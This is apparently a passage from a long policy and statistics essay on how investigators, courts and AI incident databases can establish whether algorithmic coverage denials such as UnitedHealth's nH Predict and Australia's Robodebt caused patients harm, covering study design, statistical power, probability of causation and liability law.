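Information Age reports that debts from the Robodebt scheme are known to have contributed to the suicides of two young men, and that the royal commission was "confident that these were not the only tragedies of the kind". Some news reports restated this as a claim that Robodebt caused suicides. Suicide Prevention Australia's *Media statement royal commission into the robodebt scheme* more carefully describes the scheme as adding to distress and so to the risk factors for suicide. A death can have several contributing causes, so showing that the scheme was one of them does not show how likely the person would have been to live without it.

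The commission's confidence that there were further deaths is reasonable, given that 526,000 people received notices, but it does not establish how many there were. If 12 in every 100,000 recipients would have died by suicide each year anyway, which is close to Australia's national rate, about 63 suicides a year would have had no connection to the debts. A list of everyone who died after receiving a notice would include those people.

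A small effect would be hard to detect statistically among so many unrelated deaths. A yearly total of 63 can vary by about 16 in either direction by chance, so ten additional deaths a year could easily go unnoticed. One person's file, with the dates of the letters and what the family saw and heard, may establish a link that no comparison of death rates would detect.

Osborne's *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm* reports the commission's finding that the deaths may have prompted the departments to review those individual cases internally, but never to review the debts more widely. This was a serious mistake in reasoning as well as in management. Once a review found that averaging had produced one person's debt, officials could have checked the many other debts known to come from the same formula, without waiting for more deaths.

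### Choosing the proof for an insurance case

For nH Predict, the strongest evidence of the kind found in Robodebt would be insurer logs showing that staff ended payment because the predicted date had arrived. An investigator could then determine from the file alone how the rule changed each patient's bill, and apply Medicare's criteria to see what the insurer owed. The investigator could rarely tell from the same file whether the patient's health suffered.

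A staggered rollout like Indiana's can show how many people lost care, including those who never asked for it. It is the best of the three for a regulator who has to decide about the whole system rather than the software alone.

When an insurer switched everywhere at once, leaving no unaffected region, the investigator can fall back on matching. Matching requires a good record of each patient's condition made before the first score, such as the assessment that nursing facilities complete on admission. If NaviHealth scored patients while they were still in hospital, that assessment comes too late, and the investigator would have to use the hospital's records.

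## Reading a finding of no harm

Several of the studies described so far, including the one on nH Predict, found that patients received less care but did not die more often. Yet 26% of doctors in the AMA survey said that prior authorization had led to a serious adverse event, and many patients say that a denial made them sicker. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a study can miss harm that falls on a few patients, on outcomes it did not count, or on people it did not include. The care patients did not receive may also have been unnecessary. An investigator can test each explanation, and comparisons of Medicare Advantage with traditional Medicare offer the most data.

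### Comparing whole insurance systems

One such comparison, *Postacute Care Use and Outcomes Among Medicare Advantage vs Traditional Medicare Beneficiaries*, by Roy and colleagues, found 6.3 fewer nursing facility days in Medicare Advantage. The researchers used the growth in Medicare Advantage's share of Medicare enrollees, from 32% in 2015 to 46% in 2021. They identified patients who were in Medicare Advantage in 2021 but whose traits suggested they would have been in traditional Medicare in 2015, and compared the change in outcomes for this kind of patient with the change among similar people in traditional Medicare. In the 100 days after leaving hospital, the Medicare Advantage patients' death rate was 0.3 percentage points lower than expected (margin of error 0.1 to 0.6), against a usual rate of about 11%.

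This is good evidence that Medicare Advantage did not raise deaths on average, but the matching was imperfect. The share of Medicare Advantage patients who also had Medicaid was 44% in the 2015 group and 21% in the 2021 group. The researchers adjusted for this, but such a large recorded difference suggests the groups may also have differed in ways that weren't recorded. They also excluded anyone who switched coverage within 100 days of leaving hospital. Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that Medicare Advantage members tend to move to traditional Medicare after a serious illness, so the study leaves out some of the patients with the most reason to complain.

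The study of Ohio state retirees has less of this problem because the retirement system ended its mandatory plan for everyone at once. In *Postacute Care for Medicare Advantage Enrollees Who Switched to Traditional Medicare*, Huckfeldt, Shier and colleagues (2024) analyzed 4,613 hospital stays for strokes and fractures among these retirees and two comparison groups, and detected no change in deaths.

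AJMC's *Medicare Advantage Patients More Likely to Experience Extended Hospital Stays Post COVID-19* (2025) describes a third study, which covered 89.3 million admissions and found that Medicare Advantage patients did worse on time in hospital. Between 2017 and 2023, the share of stays lasting at least 14 days rose from 6.7% to 8.8% in Medicare Advantage and from 5.9% to 6.5% in traditional Medicare. The researchers estimated that this added 1.8 million hospital days in 2022. Medicare Advantage admissions grew from 4.2 million to 5.9 million between 2017 and 2022 while traditional Medicare's fell, so the patients in each group also changed.

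None of the three studies can isolate the effect of a decision rule, because authorization rules, networks of facilities and copayments all differ between the two systems. Roy and colleagues say it is unclear which of these differences made stays shorter. Huckfeldt and colleagues could not tell whether the Ohio plan refused requests for inpatient rehabilitation or had few hospitals that provide it in its network.

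Traditional Medicare is also an imperfect comparison group. Werner, Coe and colleagues (2023) report in *The Value of an Additional Day of Post-acute Care* that growth in Medicare Advantage shortens nursing facility stays for all patients in a county. If insurers' rules also shorten stays for patients in traditional Medicare, the difference between the two systems understates the rules' effect.

### Harm to a few patients in an average over many

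Suppose that 10% of patients die within 90 days of leaving hospital. A rule shortens care for one patient in ten and raises those patients' risk of death by a tenth, from 10% to 11%. The effect on the average is

share of patients affected × proportional rise in their risk × usual risk = 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.001

or 0.1 percentage points. The number of patients that a study needs in each group is

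*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

where *p*₀ is the death rate without the rule and *p*₁ the rate with it. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With rates of 10.0% and 10.1%, *n* is about 1.4 million. Penn LDI puts the number of people who use nursing facilities under traditional Medicare at 1.3 million a year. If the rule covered all of them, it would cause about 1,300 deaths a year, and a study of that size would probably still miss them.

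The formula divides by the square of the difference, so a rule that affected one patient in 20 would require four times as many patients, about 5.7 million per group. For the same reason, studying only the patients whom a rule is likely to affect greatly reduces the number needed. Detecting the difference between 10% and 11% takes about 14,700 patients per group. The New Hampshire study detected harm with only 411 people under the prescription limit, partly because all of them had been taking at least three drugs a month. The investigator must choose such patients using facts from before the decision, because selecting those whom the insurer denied would reintroduce confounding.

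Comparisons of whole insurance systems can hide the harm a tool causes because they average over many patients it didn't affect. About 16% of the Medicare Advantage patients whom Roy and colleagues studied in 2021 went to a nursing facility. If a tool was used for a quarter of those stays and cut short a third of the stays it was used for, it would affect one hospital patient in 75. Even if it added 2 percentage points to each affected patient's risk of death, the average risk across all the hospital patients would rise by less than 0.03 percentage points.

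A finding of no effect also means little when a policy barely changed decisions. *Administrative Fragmentation in Health Care* (League and Shi, 2025) found that a Medicare reform consolidating billing and payment processes did not affect returns to hospital. But the reform lowered denial rates only modestly, so it was a weak test of whether denials do harm.

Dilution can also reconcile the doctors' reports with the studies. One serious event in every 10,000 prior authorization requests would be enough to account for the 26% in the AMA survey. If 10% of patients have such an event anyway, detecting the increase would take about 141 million patients per group. Across the nearly 53 million decisions that KFF counted in Medicare Advantage in 2024, one event per 10,000 would still mean about 5,300 serious events.

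### What harm a confidence interval leaves open

A study that reports "no significant increase" may have ruled out serious harm, or it may have been too small to detect it. The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data, helps distinguish the two. A reader can check whether an effect at the harmful end of that range would be large enough to matter.

In Ohio, 7.3% of the retirees died within 30 days of leaving hospital while the mandatory plan was in force. After the plan ended, their death rate rose by 1.2 percentage points relative to other Ohio members of the same insurer, with an interval from a 1.6-point fall to a 4.0-point rise. A fall after the plan ended would suggest that the plan had been harmful. The data are therefore consistent with the plan having caused up to 1.6 of the 7.3 deaths per 100 patients. Only about 70% of the hospital stays changed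 coverage, so the limit for people who switched is 1.6 ÷ 0.70, or about 2.3 deaths per 100.

Other studies that detected no rise in deaths leave very different amounts of harm open:

| Study | What patients faced | Largest harm within the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Roy and colleagues | Medicare Advantage instead of traditional Medicare | None on average |
| Huckfeldt and colleagues, compared with other Ohio members | The Ohio plan instead of a choice of coverage | 1.6 of 7.3 deaths per 100 patients |
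| Huckfeldt and colleagues, compared with Kentucky retirees | The same | 5.8 of 7.3 deaths per 100 patients |
| Einav and colleagues | One day less in a long-term care hospital | About 4% more deaths in 90 days |
| Brot and colleagues | Authorization rules on all their existing drugs instead of none | 13.8% more deaths in a year |

A study has roughly an 80% chance of detecting an effect about 1.4 times its margin of error. The Ohio study's margin was 2.8 points, so it could reliably detect only changes of about 4 points or more, and 4 points is more than half the usual death rate. The study is good evidence that the plan reduced inpatient rehabilitation, but weak evidence that the plan was safe.

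The interval from Roy and colleagues is much more informative because it excludes any average rise in deaths across the whole system. The result is still compatible with harm to nursing facility patients if Medicare Advantage helped other patients. A 1-point rise in deaths among the 16% who went to a facility would raise the overall rate by only 0.16 points, which is less than the study's margin of about 0.25.

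### Function, family care and time in hospital

A patient can survive and stay out of hospital but permanently lose the ability to walk to the bathroom alone. Roy and colleagues measured function using facility staff's records of whether patients needed help with seven activities, such as bathing, dressing and eating. Medicare Advantage patients in nursing facilities were 2.7 percentage points more likely to improve, from a base of 18.7%. But the measure is coarse, since a patient who still needs help with bathing, but much less of it, counts as unchanged.

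Patients' own accounts are less favorable. *Postacute Care Services Use and Outcomes* (Achola, Stevenson and Keohane, 2023) used a national survey that included 2,357 older people who had received rehabilitation or similar care. During care, 63.1% of Medicare Advantage members said their functioning improved, compared with 71.7% of people in traditional Medicare. By the end of care, the figures were 43.9% and 46.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The Medicare Advantage members were also somewhat more likely to report poor health, and the researchers did not know how well each person functioned at the start. The survey is a reason to ask patients directly, but it is weak evidence that the plans caused the difference.

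Studies that rely on clinical records also disagree. *Differences in Home Health Services and Outcomes* (Prusynski, D'Alonzo and colleagues, 2024) found that home-care patients in Medicare Advantage received fewer visits and were less likely to improve in self-care and mobility, but Roy and colleagues found that such patients improved more. In inpatient rehabilitation hospitals, *Assessment of Differences in Inpatient Rehabilitation Services* (Cao, Nie and colleagues, 2020) found slightly shorter stays without substantially worse function.

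The best evidence of harm that earlier evaluations missed comes from a randomized experiment. Medicare chose 75 metropolitan areas at random for a payment reform that made hospitals responsible for the cost of a knee or hip replacement and the recovery afterward. Earlier evaluations had found savings without worse outcomes for patients. *The Effects of Post-Acute Care Payment Reform* (Werner, Coe and colleagues, 2025) then looked at how patients fared at home. Fewer went to nursing facilities, and the share who needed help with daily activities when their home care ended rose by 1 to 2 percentage points, or 9% to 15%.

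Relatives probably provided most of that help. Penn LDI's *Medicare payment reform saves money on surgeries* reports that family caregivers are more likely to take leave from work, borrow money or spend their savings. Many families want the patient at home, but *Preferences for Postacute Care at Home vs Facilities* found that caregivers prefer a facility when care takes more than eight hours a day. The payment reform experiment's numbers do not apply to coverage denials, but it shows that a policy can look harmless in hospital and death records while moving work onto families.

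Most studies also leave out delays in leaving hospital. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, compared similar patients at the same hospitals in 2024 in *Estimated association between Medicare Advantage enrollment and hospitals' and post-acute care providers' finances* (2026). Medicare Advantage stays were 4.9% longer for patients going home without further care, 19.6% longer for those going to a nursing facility and 32.3% longer for those going to inpatient rehabilitation. That pattern fits delays in approving the next stage of care, though a shortage of facilities in the plans' networks could also cause it.

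Insurers usually pay a hospital a fixed sum per stay, so the hospital bears most of the cost of a delay. The patient may pay too, since plans commonly charge a copayment, such as $200, for each hospital day.

These delays can also distort comparisons of deaths. Roy and colleagues started counting when patients left hospital and excluded those who died there. In an invented example, two systems each have 10,000 patients who are ready to leave, and 1,000 in each die over the next 100 days, 30 a day at first and five a day by the end. In one system everyone leaves at once, and the measured death rate is 10.0%. In the other, patients wait two days for approval. The count leaves out the 60 who die waiting and covers the remaining 9,940 for 100 days after they leave, starting when the daily risk of death is lower. Of these, 950 die, or 9.6%, so the system with the delay looks better even though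 patients fared the same in both.

Difference-in-differences removes this error only if the extra wait stays constant, and it grew. The American Hospital Association (2025) reports that between 2017 and 2023 the average stay rose from 6 to 7.1 days in Medicare Advantage and from 5.8 to 6.3 days in traditional Medicare. But Roy and colleagues got similar results using 2015 and 2019, before most of the gap opened, so the error probably does not explain their whole finding. An investigator can avoid the error by starting the count on the day the patient entered hospital.

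### Care that nobody requested

Doctors who expect a refusal may never request authorization, and patients may give up before anyone records a denial. In the AMA survey, 79% of doctors said patients abandon treatment because of authorization problems. In survey figures from Becker's Hospital Review's *Physicians' prior auth burden*, only 20% of doctors said they always appeal an adverse decision.

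The Ohio figures suggest how much care can be lost without a refusal. Under the mandatory plan, 5 in 100 patients went to an inpatient rehabilitation hospital, compared with about 15 in 100 after it ended. If the plan had refused half of all requests, the five admissions would imply ten requests and five refusals, which would explain only half of the roughly ten missing admissions. Huckfeldt and colleagues also found that the plan's available benefits documents did not mention inpatient rehabilitation, and patients are unlikely to request or appeal for a service they don't know exists.

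Deterrence can explain why doctors see more harm than denial counts suggest, but not why the Ohio study found no rise in deaths. That study followed everyone who had been in hospital, whether or not a doctor had asked for further care, so it included the deterred patients. A study that began with requests, denials or nursing facility admissions would miss them. Starting with hospital stays probably left out few people, because people rarely avoid hospital after a stroke or a fracture, and the researchers found no change in how often retirees went to hospital for these conditions.

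### Patients helped and patients harmed

An average effect near zero can also combine benefits for some patients with harms for others. The 2023 study by Werner and colleagues found that an extra nursing facility day slightly lowered the risk of returning to hospital. The most clinically complex patients, who had the longest predicted stays, benefited most. These patients would therefore lose the most under a rule that cuts the same number of days from every stay.

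Roy and colleagues excluded many high-need patients to make the groups comparable. They left out anyone who had been in a hospital or nursing facility, or had received home care, in the previous 100 days, and anyone whose hospital stay exceeded 30 days. They acknowledge that their findings may not apply to such patients.

The effect of an insurance arrangement can differ between places as well as between patients. NBER's *Health Effects of Managed Care Delivery for Medicaid's Long-Term Services and Supports* (2026) summarizes a study of Florida and New York, which moved long-term care for poor and disabled people to private plans county by county. The quarterly risk of a hospital stay rose by 0.9 percentage points, or 4.2%, in Florida but did not detectably change in New York. An average for the two states would have understated the harm in Florida.

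A review of denials would also miss the likely mechanism in Florida. Nursing home use did not change, but flu vaccinations fell by 10% and urgent admissions for respiratory illness rose. The researchers suggest that differences in case management may have been responsible.

To test whether effects differ among patients, an investigator can divide them by their predicted need before the insurer decides, as Shi did with Medicare admissions, and estimate the effect in each group. The confidence intervals will be wider because each group is smaller. The investigator should choose the groups before seeing the outcomes, because some groups may show an effect by chance.

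### Days of care that did little good

The remaining explanation is that patients did not need much of the care. Traditional Medicare pays nursing facilities well above their costs, which MedPAC says gives them a strong incentive to provide more care. Stays became about nine days shorter in the traditional Medicare group that Roy and colleagues studied, so facilities cut days even where insurers were not reviewing stays. Penn LDI estimates that traditional Medicare would save about $3.4 billion a year if its patients used nursing facilities only as much as Medicare Advantage patients do.

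Two other findings support this explanation. Werner and colleagues (2023) found that the savings from fewer returns to hospital did not cover the cost of an extra nursing facility day. McKnight's, a trade publication for long-term care, describes research finding that post-acute care in traditional Medicare fell where Medicare Advantage was more common, without worse short-term outcomes. Traditional Medicare was not refusing these patients care, so the result is evidence about the value of the care itself.

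If the lost days had little value, patients should also report recovering as much function, families should not have to do more, and the sickest patients should do no worse. The evidence on function is mixed, the payment experiment found more need for help at home, and Roy and colleagues excluded many of the sickest patients. Low-value care is therefore a good explanation for the steady death rates, but a much less certain one for the other outcomes. How relevant this explanation is to nH Predict also depends on whose stays the tool shortened. Staff may have removed mostly wasted days if they used the tool to end long stays by patients who had recovered. But if they used it to limit every patient to an average stay, they would have cut care for the slowest to recover, who are often the most likely to benefit from staying.

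## From average harm to one person's case

Average risks help estimate the chance that a denial harmed a particular patient, but they do not identify which patients it harmed. The law sets how high that chance must be.

### The probability of causation

The probability of causation is the chance that a harmed patient would have escaped the harm if the insurer had kept paying. In symbols it is

P(Y(0) = 0 | D = 1, Y = 1)

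where D = 1 means that the insurer ended coverage and Y = 1 that the patient returned to hospital. Nobody can observe Y(0) for these patients, so data usually give a range instead of a single number. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out the narrowest range the data allow. Let *r*₁ be the risk after a denial and *r*₀ the risk for comparable patients without one. If *r*₁ is the higher of the two, the limits are:

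lowest possible = (*r*₁ − *r*₀) ÷ *r*₁

highest possible = the smaller of *r*₁ and 1 − *r*₀, divided by *r*₁

Suppose that 6% of patients return to hospital after a denial and 4% would have returned without one. The lower limit is (6 − 4) ÷ 6, or 33%, and the upper limit is 100%. The range is this wide because very different patterns of harm produce the same two risks. Here are the extremes for 1,000 patients who were denied:

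| | Denials help nobody | Denials help as many people as the risks allow |
|---|---|---|
| Return to hospital either way | 40 | 0 |
| Return only because of the denial | 20 | 60 |
| Stay out of hospital only because of the denial | 0 | 40 |
| Total returns after denial | 60 | 60 |
| Total returns without denial | 40 | 40 |
| Probability of causation | 33% | 100% |

The probability is exactly 33% only if denials never keep anyone out of hospital, an assumption epidemiologists call "no prevention". This would be fairly safe to assume if the insurer denied a walking frame. It is doubtful for nursing facility stays, because going home early spares some patients an infection, and 33% is then a minimum. So if an insurer proves that early discharge helps some patients, it raises the probability that it harmed the others, as long as the overall difference in risk stays the same.

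### Doubling the risk

American civil courts generally ask whether the defendant's act more likely than not caused the harm, which means a probability above 50%. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often turned this into a simpler test of whether the exposure more than doubled the risk. The test follows from the lower limit, which is the same as

1 − 1 ÷ RR

where RR is the relative risk, *r*₁ ÷ *r*₀. A relative risk of exactly 2 gives 50%. With risks of 6% and 4% the ratio is 1.5, and the claimant fails. With risks of 9% and 4% the ratio is 2.25, the floor is 56%, and the claimant passes.

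The relative risk of entering a nursing home under New Hampshire's limit of three prescriptions a month was 1.8 among all the patients studied and 2.2 among the heaviest users of the study drugs. These ratios give floors of 44% and 55% on the probability that the limit caused a patient's admission. A court applying the more-likely-than-not test would compensate the heaviest users and reject the other patients' claims, despite the small difference in risk. But the margin of error for the first ratio, 1.2 to 2.6, allows a floor anywhere from 17% to 62%.

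A claimant who passes the test has a strong case if the two groups were comparable. Failing is much weaker evidence against a claimant, because the true probability can be well above the floor. The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland, whose 1989 work Tian and Pearl cite, objected to the test partly for this reason. Studies count how many people had an outcome by a certain date, and an exposure can make an outcome happen sooner without changing that count. Suppose 60 of 1,000 patients die within a year of a denial, and 40 would have died in that time anyway. If the denials also hastened the deaths of 25 of those 40 by several months, they affected 45 of the 60 deaths, or 75%, but the ratio is still 1.5 and the floor still 33%.

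The objection matters most for very old patients. Nearly all 90-year-olds die within 15 years whatever an insurer does, so the ratio over that period would be close to 1 even if denials had shortened many lives.

### Allowing for whom the insurer refused

The test also gives the wrong answer when the denied patients already differed from those who kept coverage. For example, a hypothetical insurer might mostly end coverage for healthier patients.

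| | Patients | Returned to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage ended | 200 | 12 (6%) |
| Coverage continued | 800 | 40 (5%) |
| All | 1,000 | 52 (5.2%) |

Comparing 6% with 5% gives a floor of only 17%. Suppose a difference-in-differences study estimates that 44 of the 1,000 would have returned if the insurer had ended nobody's coverage. Those 44 include the 40 who returned with coverage, so only four of the denied patients would have returned anyway. The denials therefore caused at least eight of their 12 returns, or 67%.

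Tian and Pearl's general formula uses the same subtraction. In their invented example, a randomized trial of a drug suggests a 12.5% probability that the drug caused a user's death. Adding records of what happened to people who chose for themselves whether to take it raises the probability to 100%.

But the method is very sensitive to error. If the study's estimate of 44 patients were off by four, the floor would be 33% or 100% instead of 67%. A lawyer could use the method responsibly only with a large, well-designed study.

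### What the case file adds

An average over all denied patients is a poor guide to one patient's case when the investigator knows much more about that patient. Kuroki (2012) proved in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* that data on people's characteristics can narrow Tian and Pearl's limits. The next table takes the 1,000 denied patients from the first example, where the risks were 6% and 4%, and splits them by what they did after the denial.

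| After the denial | Patients | Returned to hospital | Would have returned if the insurer had kept paying | Lowest probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed and paid for the same care | 500 | 20 | 20 | 0% |
| Went home, and the doctor agreed | 200 | 13 | 8 | 38% |
| Went home, though the doctor had ordered a longer stay | 300 | 27 | 12 | 56% |
| All | 1,000 | 60 | 40 | 33% |

Patients don't decide whether to stay until after the denial, so the investigator has to estimate the fourth column from patients who kept their coverage and looked similar on facts recorded before the denial.

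The first thing to check is usually whether the patient got the care anyway. Gene Lokken, whose family paid for his care, falls in the first row. For that row, the arithmetic alone allows any probability from 0% to 100%. But if the care didn't change, the denial could have damaged a patient's health only through stress or lost money, so the true probability is probably close to zero. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) formalizes this kind of reasoning, using partial knowledge of how causes connect to rule out some possibilities.

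Carol Clemens, who fell three days after going home, belongs in the third row. Her doctor had ordered at least two more weeks in the facility, which is evidence that she would otherwise have been there on the day she fell. A fall a month after she left would be a weaker case, because she might have been home by then even if her insurer had fully supported her stay.

Timing can also rule out a cause. Mrs. S lost a leg after fighting six denials, but she already had her pressure wounds before the last denial, so that denial cannot have caused them.

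The investigator must then consider other causes. Clemens had entered the facility after a life-threatening collapse. Staff probably would have prevented a fall that happened while she was walking to the bathroom alone, but they might not have prevented one caused by fainting again. Notes from the ambulance crew or the emergency department could change the probability that the denial led to her fall more than any study could.

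All of these figures concern the denial, and the probability that the *score* caused the harm is lower. Suppose there is a 56% chance that the denial caused a fall and a 60% chance that reviewers would have continued coverage without the score. If the two are independent, the chance that the score caused the fall is 0.56 × 0.60, or about 34%. The patient would win against an insurer that is responsible for its denials no matter how it makes them, but lose against a company that only supplied the software.

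### What the claims against UnitedHealth require

Not every lawsuit over a denial needs this kind of proof. It depends on what the patient wants the court to compensate:

| What the patient seeks | What the patient must link to the insurer's conduct | Medical evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the premium back | Paying more than the plan was worth | Little or none |
| The cost of care the patient paid for | Losing coverage that a proper decision would have continued | Whether the patient qualified for care on those dates |
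| Damages for an injury | The injury | What would have happened with the care |
| Damages for a death | The death | The same, often complicated by other illnesses |

The class action over nH Predict, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, now rests on the first two rows. The amended complaint made seven claims, none of them for wrongful death. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of them:

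- **Allowed to proceed:** breach of contract, and breach of the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing.
- **Dismissed:** unjust enrichment, insurance bad faith, negligence per se under Oregon law, unfair insurance practices under Minnesota law, and unfair competition under California law.

Federal Medicare standards override state law on the same subject. The five claims failed because they would have required the court to decide whether a denial was reasonable, a question those standards cover. The two surviving claims require the court only to compare what UnitedHealth did with what its plan documents promised about who would decide insurance claims. A federal judge in Kentucky reached a similar result in a case against Humana, according to Mealey's *Judge: Humana Must Face Some Claims In AI Benefits Processing Case* (2025).

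The surviving claims can therefore succeed without proof that anyone became sicker. The same reasoning suggests that a wrongful death claim based on an unreasonable denial would face the federal barrier before a jury heard any medical evidence. The case could end with a large award or none, without a finding on whether nH Predict harmed anyone's health.

The 2025 opinion is not evidence that the denials caused injuries, though readers could easily take it that way. Tunheim wrote that the denials "resulted in worsening injuries and death in some cases" and found irreparable harm, which helped excuse the plaintiffs from finishing Medicare's appeals process. But at that stage a judge must treat the complaint's factual allegations as true.

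Since then the plaintiffs have described their losses mainly as a "price premium". In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), they argue that members overpaid for plans that did not provide the promised review process. Alternatively, they seek compensation for the harm that the broken promises caused. The premium theory suits a class action because an expert might calculate everyone's overpayment by one method, whereas a claim for injuries would require a separate medical inquiry for each patient.

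Damages based on the value of the plans still require a counterfactual estimate of what the plans would have been worth if members had known how the company reviewed claims. In August 2026, UnitedHealth asked to add a defense based on the filed-rate doctrine, which bars damages that would in effect replace a price approved by a regulator. The plaintiffs reply that they are challenging the failure to deliver a service, not the price.

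UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on September 4, denies the claims and any liability. The company admits that the services Lokken received after the denial "were not covered", so part of the chain from denial to financial loss is not in dispute. Carol Clemens and another plaintiff, William Hull, have died, and their estates have taken their places. The court had not certified a class when the company filed, and the schedule sets December 31, 2026 as the date for class certification.

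### Paying for a lost chance

The more-likely-than-not test is hardest on people whose prospects were already poor. In *Herskovits v. Group Health*, a 1983 case in Washington State, a late diagnosis of lung cancer had cut a patient's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. He would probably have died within five years even with a prompt diagnosis, so his family would have recovered nothing under that test. The state's supreme court let the case go to a jury.

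Courts that accept this argument treat the lost chance itself as an injury, a doctrine called loss of chance. They often set the award by multiplying full damages by the drop in the chance. If full damages were $1 million, the award for a drop of 14 percentage points would be $140,000. Other courts have rejected the argument. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), Britain's House of Lords rejected a claim by a man whose chance of a cure had fallen from 42% to 25%.

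Proportional recovery is a related idea. Each harmed claimant receives full damages multiplied by the probability of causation, whether or not it exceeds 50%. Here is how it compares with the ordinary test for 1,000 denied patients, if denials help nobody:

| Risk with and without denial | Patients the denials harmed | Full awards under the ordinary test | Equivalent full awards under proportional recovery |
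|---|---|---|---|
| 6% and 4% | 20 | 0 | 60 × 33% = 20 |
| 9% and 4% | 50 | 90 | 90 × 56% = 50 |

Proportional recovery makes the insurer pay for the total harm it caused, which gives it the right incentive to prevent harm. But it underpays everyone the denial harmed and pays others the denial did not harm. It also requires a reliable estimate of the probability of causation, and a range of 33% to 100% leaves a lot of room for dispute in court.

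Courts have mostly applied the loss-of-chance doctrine to medical malpractice, where a doctor owed the patient a duty of care. Applying it to an insurer that stopped paying would extend the doctrine, and for Medicare Advantage plans the federal barrier would remain.

### Europe's new product liability rules

Lawmakers can also ease the burden of proof by telling courts when to presume a causal link. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) does this for defective products, including software. Member states must apply it from December 9, 2026, to products placed on the market or first used commercially on or after that date.

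A claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court has to presume the link in two situations:

1. The claimant has established that the product is defective, and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
2. The claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the link, especially because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that the link is likely.

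The preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products*, as adopted in 2024, lists having to explain how an AI system works internally as an example of such difficulty. The directive does not define "likely" as a percentage. Its preamble describes the usual national standard as often requiring a high degree of probability, so the second route should help someone who can show a plausible mechanism but not a doubled risk.

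A court must also presume that the product is defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence after the claimant has presented a plausible case. The same applies if the product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. These rules can include a legal duty for the product to log its own operation. In the nH Predict case, by contrast, the court denied the plaintiffs access to the tool's source code.

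The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. A company that made a coverage tool could show that the patient had stayed and paid for the same care, that the physician decided before seeing the score, or that reviewers without the score made the same decision on the same file. A presumption therefore requires the company, which usually holds the records, to establish what would have happened without the tool. A court may then find a causal link because the company kept poor records, and such a ruling would be weak evidence that the tool caused the injury.

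Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes a 2015 European ruling that courts could treat pacemakers from a group with an unusually high failure rate as defective without proof that the patient's own device was faulty. That reasoning could matter for software, since every copy of a given version has the same defects.

It is less certain whether the directive covers a tool like nH Predict. AI systems count as products even when customers use them through the cloud, and a company that builds a tool for its own use counts as a manufacturer. But the directive does not cover services as such, and its preamble excludes information. An insurer could argue that deciding claims is a service and that a predicted discharge date is only information. The claimant could answer that the software is the product and that ending care too early is a foreseeable result of using it. Having a human reviewer would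 not by itself protect the manufacturer, because a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability.

The kind of loss is a clearer limit. The directive compensates for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, property damage and loss of personal data, but not for pure economic loss. A European patient who fell after a premature discharge, as Clemens did, could claim for the injury and the resulting costs. A patient who stayed in care and paid for it with her savings, as Frances Walter did, would have to rely on her insurance contract or other national law.

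## What AI incident reports record about cause

A court can take years to decide whether a denial caused an injury, while the people who write AI incident reports make a similar judgment within days or from a single news article. Researchers and regulators then count those reports as cases of harm from AI, so their counts depend on how the report writers judged cause.

### How the main schemes define the link

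The AI Incident Database lists the parties to each case under the word "Alleged", so an entry requires only that someone has blamed an AI system. The database's *CSETv1 Charts* page reproduces a stricter definition that researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied to some entries. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) quotes two other definitions, one from the OECD and one from the EU AI Act.

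| Scheme | What has to lead to the harm | How close the link must be |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | The behavior of an AI system | "directly linked" |
| OECD | The development, use or malfunction of an AI system | "directly or indirectly leads to" |
| EU AI Act | An incident or malfunctioning of an AI system | "directly or indirectly leads to" |

CSET's annotators also recorded whether the technology could be "directly and clearly linked" to the outcome. According to a field description at the AI Incident Database, a "yes" means in part that the harm "may not have occurred if the technology acted differently". This is a weak counterfactual test, because almost any injury after a denial might not have happened if coverage had been approved. The AI also doesn't have to be the only cause, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of CSET's work.

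The Commission's draft has a stronger test, which counts an AI failure as a cause if its absence would have prevented, or would probably have prevented, "the harm in its concrete form". This is the same comparison as Y(1) and Y(0). The words "in its concrete form" also help with deaths that a denial hastened, since a death six months later would not have been the same harm.

However, the draft compares what happened with what would have happened without the *malfunction*, which may differ from what would have happened without the tool. It describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a failure to work as intended or as documented. If nH Predict accurately forecasts how long similar patients stay and staff end coverage on the predicted day, the software has arguably worked as documented, even if the patient still needed care. The OECD definition would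 cover this case because it includes harm from a system's use.

The OECD definition also fits gradual harm better, because it covers a "series of events" and harm to "groups of people". In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, and the Commission aims to align its reporting with the OECD's approach. A shared form would make reports from different countries easier to combine, but a report on one event would still describe only the people who were harmed.

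### What the Walter record contains

*Incident 501* in the AI Incident Database covers Frances Walter, whose insurer stopped paying the day after nH Predict's 16.6-day forecast ran out. The entry's only source is Ross and Herman's STAT article *Denied by AI* (2023).

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The insurer relied on a prediction of rapid recovery to cut off payment | The article's account |
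| Parties | NaviHealth, Security Health Plan, Walter and "Elderly patients" | The article's account |
| Incident date | June 3, 2019 | The article gives only the month |
| Year, in CSET's classification | 2023 | The year of the article, four years after the denial |
| Intangible harm | Yes, with a note about a possible civil rights violation | A CSET annotator's judgment |
| Main cause | AI | A label that software assigned |

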